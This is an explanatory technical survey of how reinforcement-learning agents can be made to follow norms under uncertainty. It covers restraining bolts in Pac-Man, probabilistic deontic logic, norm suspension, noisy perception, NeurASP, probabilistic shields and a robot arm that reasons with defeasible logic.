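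In the route example, G_max is 10 and m is 1. If avoiding collisions is the only norm and has rank 1, route A scores 1 + 0.98b and route B scores b. Route A therefore scores higher if b is below 50. With b = 10, the value Neufeld and colleagues used in their experiments, the robot would take route A.

Changing a norm's rank can change the robot's choice even when the routes stay the same. Suppose the designer adds a less important norm about noise, which both routes satisfy, and moves the collision norm up to rank 2. Route A now wins only if b² is below 50, so with b = 10 the robot switches to route B.

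Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of b in Pac-Man with the hungry and vegetarian norms, ranking the deadline for eating a ghost above the ban on eating the orange one. Since Pac-Man can miss the deadline only once per game but can eat the orange ghost twice, missing the deadline counts as much as eating 2b orange ghosts, or 20 when b = 10.

Raising b reduced missed deadlines only slightly, while Pac-Man ate considerably more orange ghosts. A weaker priority therefore led to slightly more violations of the higher norm but considerably fewer of the lower one. It also lowered the score somewhat, because eating orange ghosts earns points. The researchers searched for penalties only with b = 10 and then rescored the same candidates for other values of b, so a separate search for each value might have found better penalties.

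The score only selects among trained agents. During training, the agent still responds to penalties, as with any restraining bolt. For the vegan norm, the search produced a penalty of 1,637 points per ghost. In the merchant's small world, the penalties it found differed from those in the earlier exact calculation but led to the same policy.

### Obligations that contain a probability

A designer can also write the risk limit into the norm. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital and should avoid a children's playground. In strong wind, it moves as intended only 70 per cent of the time. Its obligation is

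⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬◇playground)].

The inner part, written in a temporal logic with probabilities, is true if the drone has at least a 75 per cent chance of never entering the playground. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that", the s stands for "strategic", and ⊗ means "ought". The whole formula means that agent α ought to follow a policy that makes the inner part true.

In this logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds under every optimal policy, meaning every policy with the highest expected utility. In the route example, the points make route A optimal, so the robot ought to take route A and to avoid collisions with a probability of at least 95 per cent. It has no obligation to avoid them with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

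Deriving obligations from expected utility gives designers a useful test of whether the reward function leads the agent to do what the law requires. These obligations differ from legal ones, since a traffic law binds drivers whether or not obeying it benefits them. Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, also derive obligations from expected utility, but they calculate it from the agent's beliefs and suggest that an agent's obligations should change as it learns more.

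The test has three steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy from the rewards and the transition probabilities.
2. Delete every action that this policy does not take.
3. Run a model checker, a program that calculates whether the remaining system satisfies the formula.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried this on a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds, and checking whether some policy could guarantee a formula took 47 to 63 seconds.

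If the optimal policy fails the test, a second algorithm repairs it. The drone's original policy takes the shortest route, which almost always leads over the playground. The algorithm makes small changes to the probability of each action in each state. While the chance of avoiding the playground is below the limit, the changes increase that chance. Once the chance is above the limit, they increase expected utility instead. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared this alternating method with one that always pursues both aims at once:

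| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original | close to 0 | 142 |
| Both aims at once | almost 100% | just under 110 |
| Alternating | about 75% | almost 120 |

No policy can avoid the playground with a probability above 99.8 per cent, because the wind may always blow the drone off course. An absolute ban therefore cannot be guaranteed, but the required 75 per cent is achievable. The alternating method only just meets this requirement, with the drone entering the playground on about one flight in four, although a much safer policy would reduce utility by only about 10 points.

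The limit therefore has to be one that people would accept if the agent always reached it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas recommend basing it on a risk analysis and on how much risk the people affected will accept.

They also tested an exception that lets the drone fly over the playground if it first visits a checkpoint where its cargo is inspected. The policy that used the exception had an expected utility below 40, so the drone did better by avoiding the playground. This is because the policy has no memory and the drone's state does not record the visit, so the drone can't switch to the short route after the checkpoint. An automaton like those in restraining bolts could record the visit.

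In a further test, the agent did not know the rewards in advance. It explored 24 randomly generated grids while a shield blocked forbidden actions. When trained only on the rewards, it relied on the shield. Without the shield, its average chance of meeting the obligation would have been below 20 per cent, well short of the required 75 per cent. With the alternating method, this chance rose during training but levelled off below 75 per cent.

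### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the same logic to look for the most profitable policy within a risk limit. Their algorithm starts from a policy that meets the limit and goes through the states one by one. In each state, it

1. calculates each action's probability of satisfying the norm, assuming that the agent follows its current policy afterwards;
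2. discards the actions whose probability is below the limit;
3. switches to the remaining action with the highest Q-value, if this increases expected utility.

The algorithm stops when no single change improves the policy. Makarova and Abbas give a proof that the final policy meets the limit and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. There may still be a better policy that requires changes in several states at once.

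The proof has a gap, because the algorithm checks the limit separately in each state. Suppose a robot must reach its goal without touching a hazard, with a probability of at least 85 per cent. It has a 90 per cent chance of getting past the hazard into a corridor, and from there its current policy always succeeds. Another action in the corridor earns more reward but succeeds only 85 per cent of the time. The algorithm accepts this action because it meets the limit in the corridor, but the robot's overall chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5 per cent. As in Huemer's problem, two risks are each acceptable but together exceed the limit. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to check the probability from the starting state after every change.

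The experiments used two worlds, with four and six states, so Makarova and Abbas could find the best policy by trying every policy. The algorithm found the best policy in the smaller world. In the larger one, a robot had to reach a certain cell with a probability of at least 30 per cent. The algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71.

Choosing some permitted actions at random helped the algorithm escape such dead ends. For a harder norm, which required the robot to avoid a hazard on its way to the goal, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

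Makarova and Abbas also point out a tension in the logic. If obligations come from utility, a norm that restricts the agent's task must come from a second, hidden reward function that makes compliance optimal. But to write that function, a designer would first have to specify which courses of events comply, and the formula already does that, so the hidden reward seems unnecessary. In practice, the algorithm treats the norm as an ordinary constraint and never uses a second reward.

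### Suspending a norm at a cost

Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms aside. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, combine conflicts and chance in a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic with a weight:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
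| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

The robot can't keep all rooms clean at all times, because a person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. A program that maximised the probability of full compliance would therefore give every policy a probability of zero and could not rank them. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend norms. At every step, the robot picks an action and decides which norms to suspend. The automaton of a suspended norm ignores that step, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Later penalties count for less, with a discount factor of 0.99. The program searches for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

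In one scenario, broken glass lies on the floor, and at each step the person has a one-in-eight chance of entering the room and being injured. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries an expected penalty of at least 5,001 (1 + 0.125 × 40,000). Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty is only 200, so the robot vacuums.

In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Reaching the person takes one step, and the call continues during that step with a probability of 0.8. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. If the robot then leaves the glass there permanently, the cleaning norm adds a cost of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot warns the person and never cleans up the glass.

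This decision depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.996, the penalty for leaving the glass would be about 254, and the robot would vacuum it up despite the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

The weights also set an implicit risk limit. If the glass were going to disappear after one step, the robot would ignore it whenever the chance of an injury was below about 0.5 per cent, because the penalty for damage to itself would exceed the expected penalty for the injury.

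An observer can see which norms the robot suspends at each step, and this is more informative than a single Q-value. But the method works only if all the transition probabilities are known, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of norms. There are 16 ways to keep or suspend four norms at each step, and more than a million for twenty norms.

### Can the learner supply the probabilities?

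DDL and ordinary ASP contain no probabilities, but arguably they don't need any. In the training method of *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the prover only has to decide whether each step breaks a norm, and the agent learns from experience how often that happens. With a penalty of 1 per collision, Q_N for route A converges to −0.02, the negative of the collision probability.

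The agent can apply a risk limit through the threshold on Q_N in lexicographic Q-learning. Neufeld's threshold of 0 allows no risk. With a threshold of −0.03, both routes would meet the limit, and the robot would take route A because it earns more points.

So the reply is right that an agent can take risk into account without probabilities in the logic. However, the norm base then no longer shows how much risk the agent may take. Someone who reads "do not collide" there can't tell whether a 2 per cent risk is acceptable, because that depends on a penalty, a threshold or the base b. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that working with logical formulas instead of rewards makes such trade-offs more transparent. This is true of the limit, which anyone can read and dispute, but the formula does not show what the agent gives up by complying, which for the drone is 22 points or more.

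Q_N also depends on how soon a violation would occur, as well as how likely it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain violation 37 steps away has a Q_N of about −0.02, the same as a 2 per cent chance of an immediate one. An agent using a threshold on Q_N would treat the two alike, although most people would not.

Rare violations are also hard to learn about, because the agent has to experience them to learn how likely they are. If a collision happens on one trip in 10,000, an agent that trains for 10,000 trips has a 37 per cent chance of never having one, which would leave it with no evidence that the route is dangerous. A model checker can calculate such small probabilities exactly, but only if someone supplies a correct model of the environment.

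Some recent deontic logics also lack probabilities. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) lets norms depend on what an agent believes or considers possible, and the agent minimises the weighted sum of violations. A designer could use this to require a car to slow down if it considers a collision possible. But the logic has no degrees of belief, so the car would have the same duty to slow down whether the chance of a collision was one in a million or one in two.

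A designer could keep the limit readable without adding probabilities to the logic. A separate program can compare a car's speed with the speed limit and add the fact `tooFast`. It could likewise compare the estimated risk of a collision with a stated limit and add the fact `tooRisky`. An ordinary DDL rule could then forbid the action, and an inspector could find the limit in one place. The inspector would still have to check how the program estimates the risk.

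## What happens when the agent gets sensor data instead of facts?

DDL and ASP reason from facts that are either true or false, and every method described so far relies on a labelling function that always supplies the correct ones. A delivery robot on a real street would have to get statements like `lane` and `blocked` from a detector, usually a neural network trained on images, and detectors make errors.

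The effect of an error depends on how the agent uses the norms. If a run-time supervisor receives a false `lorry` fact, the permission applies and the robot may enter the cycle lane even though the road is clear. With automata, an error can also affect later results. If the detector misses the return of a library book on Wednesday, the automaton stays in the state "on loan" and registers a violation on Friday.

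### A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose a detector watches for a violation that occurs in one step out of 1,000. It recognises 99 per cent of violations and correctly passes 99 per cent of harmless steps. Over 100,000 steps, it gives these results:

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 100 | 99 |
| No violation | 99,900 | 999 |

There are about ten false alarms for each true one, so about 91 per cent of the penalties are undeserved. This share rises as the agent improves, reaching about 99 per cent when violations occur in one step out of 10,000.

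An agent can still learn from such a detector if the errors are purely random. With a penalty of r per alarm, the average penalty is 0.99r for a violation and 0.01r for any other step, so violations remain the worse choice. But the penalties from false alarms add up. In the Pac-Man experiments with restraining bolts, the penalty for eating a ghost was 1,637 points. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Pac-Man would lose an average of about 16 points per step, or 1,637 over 100 steps, while food and victory together earn him only 1,050. Letting a ghost catch him early, for a loss of 500 points, could then be the better policy.

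Systematic errors do more harm. If the detector always mistakes a painted kerb for a cycle lane, the robot learns to avoid the kerb. If the detector misses the lane in shadow, the robot learns that it can use the lane there without penalty. Neufeld and colleagues warn that an incorrect or noisy labelling function can slow learning and lead to a worse policy.

A second detector helps if its errors are independent of those of the first. If the first detector has raised an alarm, an alarm from the second raises the probability of a real violation from 9 to about 91 per cent. Two consecutive images from the same camera are a poor substitute, because the same shadow is likely to cause the same error in both.

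### Pac-Man from images

Neufeld and colleagues also trained Pac-Man agents on pictures of the game instead of the list of features used in their main experiments. The program converts each picture to greyscale, shrinks its height and width to a third, and combines it with the next picture so that the network can detect motion. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, extracts features. Further layers combine these with the current state of each automaton and estimate the Q-values.

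| Norms | Violations per game without the norms | Violations per game after training with them | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 3.65 | 0.0009 | 88% | 837 |
| Vegetarian | 1.82 | 0.10 | 90% | 1,176 |
| Hungry | 0.71 | 0.14 | 65% | 1,260 |
| Hungry, best training run | 0.71 | 0.07 | 86% | 1,500 |

The vegan agents ate about one ghost in 1,000 games, fewer than the vegan agents trained on features. The vegetarian agents ate about twice as many forbidden ghosts as the vegetarian agents trained on features. Scared ghosts are hard to tell apart because they turn a very pale orange or a very pale blue, and the conversion to greyscale leaves only a difference in shade. Only the vegetarian agents need to see this difference, because their ban on eating ghosts has an exception for one colour.

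Training failed for the norm bases that combine the vegan ban with the duty to eat a ghost early. The agent is penalized immediately for eating a ghost, but only when the score reaches 100 for not having eaten one. By then it has made many moves and cannot easily connect the penalty with the missed opportunity. Neufeld and colleagues plan to try intermediate rewards, as other researchers have done with similar automata.

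The game software still supplied exact labels, which determined both the penalties and the states of the automata, so these experiments do not test whether an agent can recognise the facts that norms mention. An agent that confused the two ghosts still received the correct penalty every time and could learn from it. Neufeld and colleagues argue that a separate object detector could provide the labels, which would keep the problems of perception and compliance apart, but they have not yet tested this.

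### Tracking probabilities through an automaton

An agent can also keep a probability for each fact instead of deciding whether it is true. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward machines, which are automata that track an agent's progress through a task.

In one task, the agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The grid has 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. If a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time detects coffee, Bayes' rule puts the probability at

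(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The agent therefore assigns a probability of 65 per cent to the state "has coffee" and 35 per cent to the starting state. Its neural network receives these probabilities and the agent's position, so the agent can learn whether to go back to the machine to make sure.

Parac and colleagues' system also has to learn the automaton. It samples possible true histories from the noisy ones and uses inductive logic programming to find an ASP program that fits most of them. In the main tests, the noisy sensor's detections were right 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time. The system usually did about as well as an agent given the correct automaton, although its results worsened on the hardest grid task at the 80 per cent level. An older method that treats sensor readings as true mostly worked with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones.

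The noise was milder than these percentages suggest. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a sensor must be right about 99.5 per cent of the time for 80 per cent of its detections to be correct. The method also assumes that the agent learns with certainty whether it completed the task, for instance from a human supervisor. This feedback shows when the automaton is wrong. Norms often lack such feedback, since a robot that cuts through a cycle lane may still deliver its parcel and receive no signal that it broke a rule.

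### Neural networks that feed an ASP program

When several facts are uncertain, a program has to work out how likely each legal conclusion is. *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) links a neural network to an ASP solver for this purpose. The network assigns probabilities to the possible facts, and the solver finds the answer sets for each combination. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the answer sets that contain it.

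NeurASP's published tests do not involve norms, but the method would apply to the delivery robot. Suppose the network gives `lane` a probability of 0.8 and `blocked` a probability of 0.3. The robot breaks the ban on the cycle lane if it is in the lane and the road is not blocked, so the probability of a violation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. This calculation assumes that errors in the two readings are independent, which they are not if sun glare affects both.

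Rules can also correct the network's mistakes. Yang, Ishay and Lee trained a small network to read pictures of Sudoku puzzles. After training on 15 boards, it read 15 per cent of the test boards without a mistake. The figure rose to 49 per cent when the solver rejected readings that repeated a digit in a row, column or box, and to 71 per cent when it also rejected readings that made the puzzle unsolvable.

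A programmer can't use norms to correct perception the way they can use the rules of Sudoku, because a robot can break the rules of the road, while a valid Sudoku board always obeys its rules. If a solver rejected every interpretation of the sensor data in which the robot drives fast in the cycle lane, it would miss the violations it is supposed to find. It can safely correct perception only with statements that hold whatever the robot does, such as that the robot cannot be in two places at once.

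NeurASP can train the network and apply the rules together, so people need to label only the conclusion, not each fact. Yang (2020), in *Extending Answer Set Programs with Neural Networks*, reported that this took much longer than ordinary training because of the solver calls. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) reduces the time substantially and reports high accuracy on arithmetic with pictures of playing cards, a task with tens of thousands of answer sets. *Neural Decision-Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (2026) replaces the solver with a neural approximation and tests it on arithmetic with handwritten digits. Both tasks are much simpler than interpreting sensor data from a busy street.

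Another risk of training on conclusions alone is a reasoning shortcut. Suppose people label only whether the robot has broken the rule against driving fast in the lane. A network that swaps the two concepts, reporting `fast` when the robot is in the lane and `lane` when it is fast, still reaches the right verdict every time. The error appears only when someone adds a norm that mentions just one of them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses ASP to check before deployment whether the rules leave only one meaning for each concept. In this example they do not, so someone would have to label some of the facts directly.

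### Shields that weigh noisy detections

A filter has to decide what to do with an action that is probably forbidden. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, make such actions less likely instead of blocking them. Their shield calculates the probability that each action a is safe in state s and adjusts the policy π accordingly:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s),

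where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy.

In their example, a car's detectors report an obstacle in front with a probability of 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. Accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90 per cent of the time, so accelerating is safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose that steering into an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking and doing nothing are safe.

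| Action | Original policy | Chance that it is safe | Adjusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 50% | 28% | 27% |
| Steer right | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Steer left | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| Brake | 10% | 100% | 19% |
| Do nothing | 10% | 100% | 19% |

The adjustment raises the car's chance of staying safe from 52 to 68 per cent. Yang, Marra and colleagues prove that the shield never makes a policy less safe, but the shield sets no limit on the remaining risk. Accelerating is still the most likely action here, although it usually ends in a crash. The method therefore also penalises unsafe policies during training to improve the original policy.

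The tests used a simple grid world, a version of Pac-Man with fire ghosts, and a car-racing game. The detectors were more than 99 per cent accurate. Agents with the probabilistic shield committed 24.5 per cent fewer violations than agents with a conventional shield, which rounds each reading to true or false. With perfect sensors the reduction was 25.7 per cent, so most of the advantage must come from something other than the treatment of noise, probably the way the shield takes part in training.

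Looking further ahead made the agents safer but soon became too slow. In Pac-Man, one evaluation took 0.01 seconds with a horizon of one step, 0.66 seconds with three steps and 27 seconds with four. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that specifying exactly what may happen over several steps can be cumbersome.

Other shields are designed to provide a guarantee. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single estimate with a set of values that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent of the time. After any action the shield allows, the agent very likely still has a way to stay safe for a limited number of steps. The shield doesn't need a precise model of the detector's errors, and in a case study it led to unsafe states less often than shields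 that assume perfect perception. But a shield may leave the agent with no permitted action, even when perception is perfect, and this becomes more likely as the shield has to allow for more states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) continues this line of work.

All these shields enforce safety requirements. A shield for norms would also need to handle permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations, and to choose the lesser evil when every action is probably forbidden.

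### Norms about what the agent believes

Legislators could also write norms that take the agent's uncertainty into account. The doxastic deontic logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguishes two versions of a rule for a self-driving car ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"):

- Do not move right if you believe that a cyclist is there.
- Do not move right if you cannot rule out that a cyclist is there.

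Only the second version binds a car whose camera view is blocked. Suppose an ambulance approaches from behind, and the car ought to move right to let it pass. Not moving right has a weight of 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there has a weight of 2. The car does not know whether a cyclist is there.

| | Cyclist present | No cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

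The agent chooses the action whose worst case is least bad, so the car stays where it is. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possible situations because they need not be equally likely. If there is in fact no cyclist, staying is the wrong choice, even though it was the best one given the car's beliefs.

Engesser and Ciabattoni show that this gap disappears if every norm refers to the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. The duty to make way then becomes "move right if you believe an ambulance is coming and can rule out a cyclist". A car that stays in place because it cannot rule out a cyclist now breaks no norm. The problem also becomes a maximum satisfiability problem, in which a solver looks for the solution that minimizes the total weight of broken constraints. Efficient solvers exist for these, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented or tested their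 method.

The second condition excludes the false alarms of the 99 per cent detector, because it allows the agent to be unsure whether a cyclist is there but not to believe in one who isn't. Rewriting the norms also gives a car with a poor camera fewer duties towards ambulances, since such a car can rarely rule out a cyclist. A natural remedy would be a duty to check for cyclists or to keep the camera clean. The logic can express duties to act, but not a duty to hold a particular belief.

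### A robot arm that works from a camera

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of legal reasoning with imperfect perception. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube to the opposite side of a three-by-three grid. The program receives only a camera image and the arm's joint readings. It uses planning instead of RL and runs DDL on Governatori's ASP implementation.

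The centre cell is off limits. A yellow sign obliges the arm to push the cube into a yellow check-in cell. The sign then turns green, which permits entry to the centre, or red if the cube has already been there. Red creates a duty to enter the centre, which conflicts with the ban. DDL derives neither the duty nor the ban, and a further rule requires the arm to stop moving when this conflict is unresolved. If the cube is in the centre illegally, the arm has a compensatory duty to push it out.

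At each step, the program

1. encodes the camera image as a list of numbers;
2. uses a world model, a neural network that predicts the effects of actions, to predict the result of each possible push;
3. reads the cube's position and the sign's colour from these numbers with small trained models called probes;
4. discards pushes that would break a rule, according to the DDL reasoner and the predicted position;
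5. carries out the first push of the best remaining plan, and then plans again.

Each version of the planner made 400 runs:

| Planner | Runs in which the cube stayed out of illegal cells |
|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | about 11% |
| Adds a cost for each predicted violation | about 45% |
| Discards predicted violations | 64.7% |
| Discards them, with a safety margin of 4 cm | 88.7% |
| Discards them, with exact facts from the simulator | 93% |

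Errors in perception and prediction therefore account for most of the violations by the planner that discards illegal pushes. The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, and the cells were about 13 cm wide. In 1 per cent of cases, it was off by at least 19 cm, which is more than the width of a cell. A 4 cm margin absorbs a typical error but not one that large. The planner without a margin reached its goal in only 66 per cent of runs, partly because a violation could turn the sign red and stop the arm. The planner that ignored the rules reached its goal in almost 100 per cent of runs.

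False alarms were also common. In 68 of the 129 cases (53 per cent) where the program imposed the duty to push the cube out of the centre, the cube was not in the centre. A secondary duty that depends on a violation is especially prone to false alarms, because violations are rare compared with the occasions when a detector can wrongly report one.

The program logs each rule that applies and the facts behind it. Waldner and colleagues compared this log with the simulator's data to separate perception errors from reasoning errors. On a real robot, an investigator would need another source of evidence, because the log would list a false fact the same way as a true one.

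Even exact positions would not determine what the law requires. The ban on the centre cell can apply to the cube's midpoint or its whole area, and to its entire path or only where it comes to rest, even though the ban contains no vague term like "safe". When Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under these readings, the planner's compliance with the ban ranged from 65.5 to 97.8 per cent. The reasoning took 17 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push.

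### Traffic control

According to TU Wien Informatics' *NEST project selected for funding by the FFG!* (2026), the Viennese researchers and their partners want to develop city traffic control that learns from experience and treats pedestrians, cyclists, public transport and cars fairly under explicit norms. They also plan to study whether language models can translate such norms into logic. The Austrian Research Promotion Agency is providing €1 million for the project, Neuro-symbolic Ethical Safe Traffic. Bartocci coordinates it, and the partners include the Austrian Institute of Technology and the traffic-technology company Kapsch TrafficCom.

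The project will generate its test scenarios with SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. A simulator can report the exact position of every cyclist, so the researchers would have to add detection errors to test how the system copes with them. Such errors could affect fairness. If the cameras at a junction miss cyclists more often than cars, a controller that shares out green time by the number of people waiting would give cyclists too little, even if it followed its norms perfectly.
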